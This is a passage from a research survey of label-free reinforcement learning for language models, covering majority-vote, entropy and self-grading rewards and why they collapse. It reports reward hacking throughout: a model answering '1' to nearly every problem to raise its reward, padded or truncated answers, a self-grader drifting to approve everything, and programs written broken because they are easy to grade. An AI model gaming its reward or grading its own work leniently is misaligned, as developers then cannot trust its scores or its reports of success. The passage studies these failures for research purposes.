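*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained with majority voting, learned to answer "1" to almost every problem. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The model was right only when the correct answer happened to be 1, as it was for about 2.4% of the problems.

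Other intrinsic rewards fail in different ways. The probability reward favours short answers, because multiplying token probabilities penalises length. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and a hundred have less than 0.003%. The two entropy rewards average over tokens, which removes this penalty but encourages repetition, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Policies trained on them padded their answers with repeated text. Self-certainty and majority voting degraded most slowly in He and colleagues' comparison.

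### Why it helps at first

Sharpening a policy's existing preferences improves its accuracy if its most common answers are usually right. Suppose that on 60 of 100 problems, the policy's most common answer is right and it gives that answer half the time. On the other 40, its most common answer is wrong and it gives the right answer a tenth of the time. Its average accuracy is 34%. If training makes the policy always give its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, though the policy has learned nothing new about any problem. But it can no longer solve any of the other 40, even with repeated sampling. Before training, 32 samples per problem would have included a right answer to nearly all of them.

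If the most common answer is right on only 20 of the 100 problems, the same training raises accuracy from 18% to just 20%.

He et al. looked for this effect by training on 25 problems, one at a time, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward. On 22 of them, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. On the other three, its preferred answer changed, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong.

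Training sometimes raises a policy's accuracy above that of its original majority vote, which sharpening alone could not do. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 66.4% to 85.2% after training on votes.

They explain this by looking at whole batches, because training adds up the updates from many problems and applies the total to one set of parameters. In the batches they measured, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output. A wrong label therefore has little effect on the model's output for that problem, and the effects of wrong labels on different problems tend to cancel out unless they push the model in the same direction.

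Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from votes with those from true answers on five models. After correcting for sampling noise, the two pointed in the same direction, within the margin of error, on every model. The researchers also flipped 20% of the true-answer rewards at random, which left the direction of the expected update unchanged. When they flipped the same share by a rule, choosing the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones, the cosine between the resulting update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

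At the start of their training run, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. The model had not trained on these problems, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

This accounts for the early gains but not for the full benefit of training with true answers. On all of MATH-500, training with votes raised the accuracy of a 64-sample vote from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%. The runs covered only 20 steps of one model from the Qwen family, whose members sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

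Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, also find gains beyond sharpening. They train a policy to imitate, token by token, what it would write if it could see solutions that agree with the majority. After training, the policy solved problems it had previously failed in all 32 attempts, and its majority vote became more accurate. The improved vote is stronger evidence than the newly solved problems, because a policy that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 19% chance of failing 32 times in a row.

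### Why more problems can make it worse

He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 while keeping the number of updates at 600. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems held in all three repeats.

This is surprising, because with 32 problems the policy trains on each one 600 times and could easily become certain of a wrong answer. It does become certain, but this has little effect on other problems. He and colleagues suggest that the policy learns isolated facts about the 32 problems without changing its general behaviour. After 600 steps, the 512-problem policy had moved about twice as far from the base model as the 32-problem policy, measured by KL divergence.

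*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that collapse arises because problems share parameters. A small drift common to many problems, such as a slight preference for the answer 1, gets reinforcement from all of them at once. In Ding's mathematical model, collapse begins abruptly once there are enough problems, and fewer are needed when they are more strongly coupled. In a small Transformer, removing the shared direction from the updates prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back.

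Shared parameters thus help explain both the rise and the fall. A varied batch cancels errors specific to particular problems within one update, but whatever the errors have in common can build up over hundreds of updates. Wilson and colleagues saw a hint of this even over nine steps, as errors accumulated slightly faster than they would have if their directions were unrelated.

Intrinsic rewards are most useful for test-time training, in which a developer trains a model on the same problems it has to solve, because training on small sets is stable. He and colleagues trained a model this way on 40 competition problems. It improved on those problems and on another competition, and did not collapse.

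They also report modest gains on two competition sets when almost all of the training votes were wrong. For this test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was wrong and trained the model on its votes. In a related test, training on single problems with mostly wrong rewards corrected the model's answers to two other problems. But those were the same two problems that had changed from wrong to right when the model trained on them directly. The model was evidently already close to solving them, so the corrections are little evidence of how often training on wrong answers helps.

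How long a model lasts before collapsing may help predict how much it would gain from ordinary RLVR. Among seven base models, the first to collapse, at step 34, gained 0.4 points on AIME 2024 from training on true answers, while the last, at step 383, gained 17.1 points. He and colleagues define collapse as reward accuracy below 1%, which requires an answer key to measure, although they say the test doesn't need one. Five of the seven models were from the Qwen family and the other two collapsed first, so the time to collapse may partly reflect a model's family.

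Refinements to the vote, such as discarding uncertain labels, reduce confirmation bias. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, refinements with no outside signal delayed collapse but could not correct a consensus that was systematically wrong. In one study, adding true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only when the researchers targeted the problems instead of choosing them at random.

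### Models that grade their own answers

A policy can also judge its own answers explicitly. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) had the model grade itself against a checklist. If the task is to write a three-item list that names Paris but avoids the word "travel", the checklist has three requirements. The model answers yes or no to each, and the reward depends on how many it marks as met.

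When one set of parameters is used both to write answers and to grade them, the reward can rise because the answers improve or because the grading becomes more lenient, and the training objective doesn't distinguish between the two. The model is also likely to overrate the answers it produces most easily, since the same learned tendencies produce both the answer and the grade. In the experiment, the model drifted towards saying yes to everything, and its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell by almost 19 points.

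Dash and colleagues added four safeguards. They trained the model to grade using examples with known verdicts. They also trained it to grade its own recent answers, using only verdicts on which repeated votes mostly agreed. They averaged several votes per requirement when computing the reward, and they penalised "yes" votes on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole.

| Who graded the answers | Training steps | IFEval |
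|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, no safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Exact rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The runs differ in length, so only large differences mean much. The fixed copy was no better a grader than the starting model, yet training against it left the score unchanged. This suggests that the collapse happened because the grader changed along with the policy, and not because of poor grading alone. The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points, but partly by adding known verdicts, much as Arazo and colleagues kept labelled images in every batch. Separate, stronger graders still produced much larger gains.

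### Training the grader against real results

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) also trained one model to write and grade programs, but they rewarded its grading for matching real test results. The model compares two programs and gives each a score, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Even with real test results, they had to guard against two kinds of collapse.

In the "Safe Bet Collapse", the model gives every program a score of 0.5. If the reward is one minus the distance from the truth, this always earns 0.5, so a model that can't tell good programs from bad ones loses nothing by hedging. Singh and colleagues therefore gave no reward for a score more than 0.2 away from the truth. This forces the model to choose scores near 0 or 1, but it makes the scores less calibrated. For example, if the model thinks a program has a 60% chance of being right, a score of 1 earns 0.6 on average,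 while a score of 0.6 earns nothing.

In the "Empty Solution Loop", the model writes empty or plainly broken programs because they are easy to grade correctly. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues train the grading only on pairs that contain at least one correct program. A model that writes only bad programs then gets no reward for grading them.

With these rules, a 4-billion-parameter model improved at both programming and grading. On three benchmarks, its pass@1 was 2.7 to 8.7 points higher than that of a model trained only to write programs.

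Comparing programs in pairs also helped with a common fault of self-grading, where a model gives nearly everything full marks. On one problem, a model graded 16 of its own programs one at a time, gave 12 of them 10 out of 10, and then selected one that was too slow. When it compared the programs in pairs, it selected a correct one.

### Votes that need a proof

*JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the majority vote but uses it only to choose which answer to check. A system built around the proof checker Lean then tries to prove that answer. If it succeeds, the samples with that answer earn a reward of 1. Checking only one answer per problem limits the computation needed.

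When the system can't prove an answer, the answer may be wrong, or it may be right but too hard to prove. Chen and colleagues handle this case with a fallback called ResZero. Suppose that four of eight samples give the answer 12, three give 15 and one gives 9, and the system can't prove 12. ResZero assigns a reward of almost zero to the 12s, about +0.09 to the 15s and about −0.25 to the 9. In effect, it sets aside the most common answer and favors the most common of the rest. If 12 was right, training reinforces 15, which is wrong.

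The table shows average scores on nine benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and programming.

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, no proofs | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Proof, otherwise majority vote | 28.3 | 30.6 | 34.2 |
| Proof, otherwise nothing | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof, otherwise ResZero | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

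Under Chen and colleagues' formula, the first two rows use the same reward, since the majority answer earns 1 whether or not a proof succeeds. The gaps of 4 and 7 points between these rows on the Qwen models must come from chance or from some other difference between the runs, so the second row doesn't support the paper's claim that rewarding an unproved majority speeds up collapse. These gaps are larger than JURY-RL's lead of 1 to 3 points over plain voting. That lead appears on all three models, which is encouraging, but its size is uncertain.

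The proofs are also not fully reliable. About 15% of the answers the system accepted were wrong, and it missed 12% of the right ones. Chen and colleagues attribute these errors to the steps before the proof, such as translating the problem into Lean. A language model acting as judge accepted more of the right answers, but 24% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

JURY-RL's pass@k on mathematics was 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than with true-answer training, which suggests that it preserves the range of problems the model can solve within k attempts. Chen and colleagues also report that the policy kept giving many different answers per problem, whereas policies trained on plain votes soon settled on one. But when a problem has only one right answer, the additional answers are wrong. They may show that the policy is still exploring, but they don't show that it can solve the problem in more ways.

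### When checking is easier than solving

Self-grading worked better in He and colleagues' experiment with Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle that Zhou and Li also used. Finding a solution may take many attempts, but checking one only requires doing a single calculation and looking at which numbers were used. He and colleagues trained models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles, and each model checked its own solutions.

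Around step 200, reward accuracy dipped as the policy began producing wrong answers that its own checks accepted. It then recovered and stayed above 0.5, while the share of correct solutions kept rising. By the end of training, both models performed much better than models trained to reduce their entropy.

The smaller base model learned with only one of two sets of instructions for checking. A version already trained to follow instructions learned with both, and its accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%.

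A program can check both Countdown solutions and IFEval requirements exactly, so the availability of an exact check doesn't explain the contrast with *Soft-SVeRL*. The contrast may depend on how easily the model itself can check answers. Evaluating a short sum is easier for a language model than counting the words in a long answer. The training also differed, because Dash and colleagues' unprotected run trained writing and grading jointly on the model's own verdicts. To show which difference matters, researchers could run both methods on the same task and use an exact program to count how many wrong answers each model approved as training went on.
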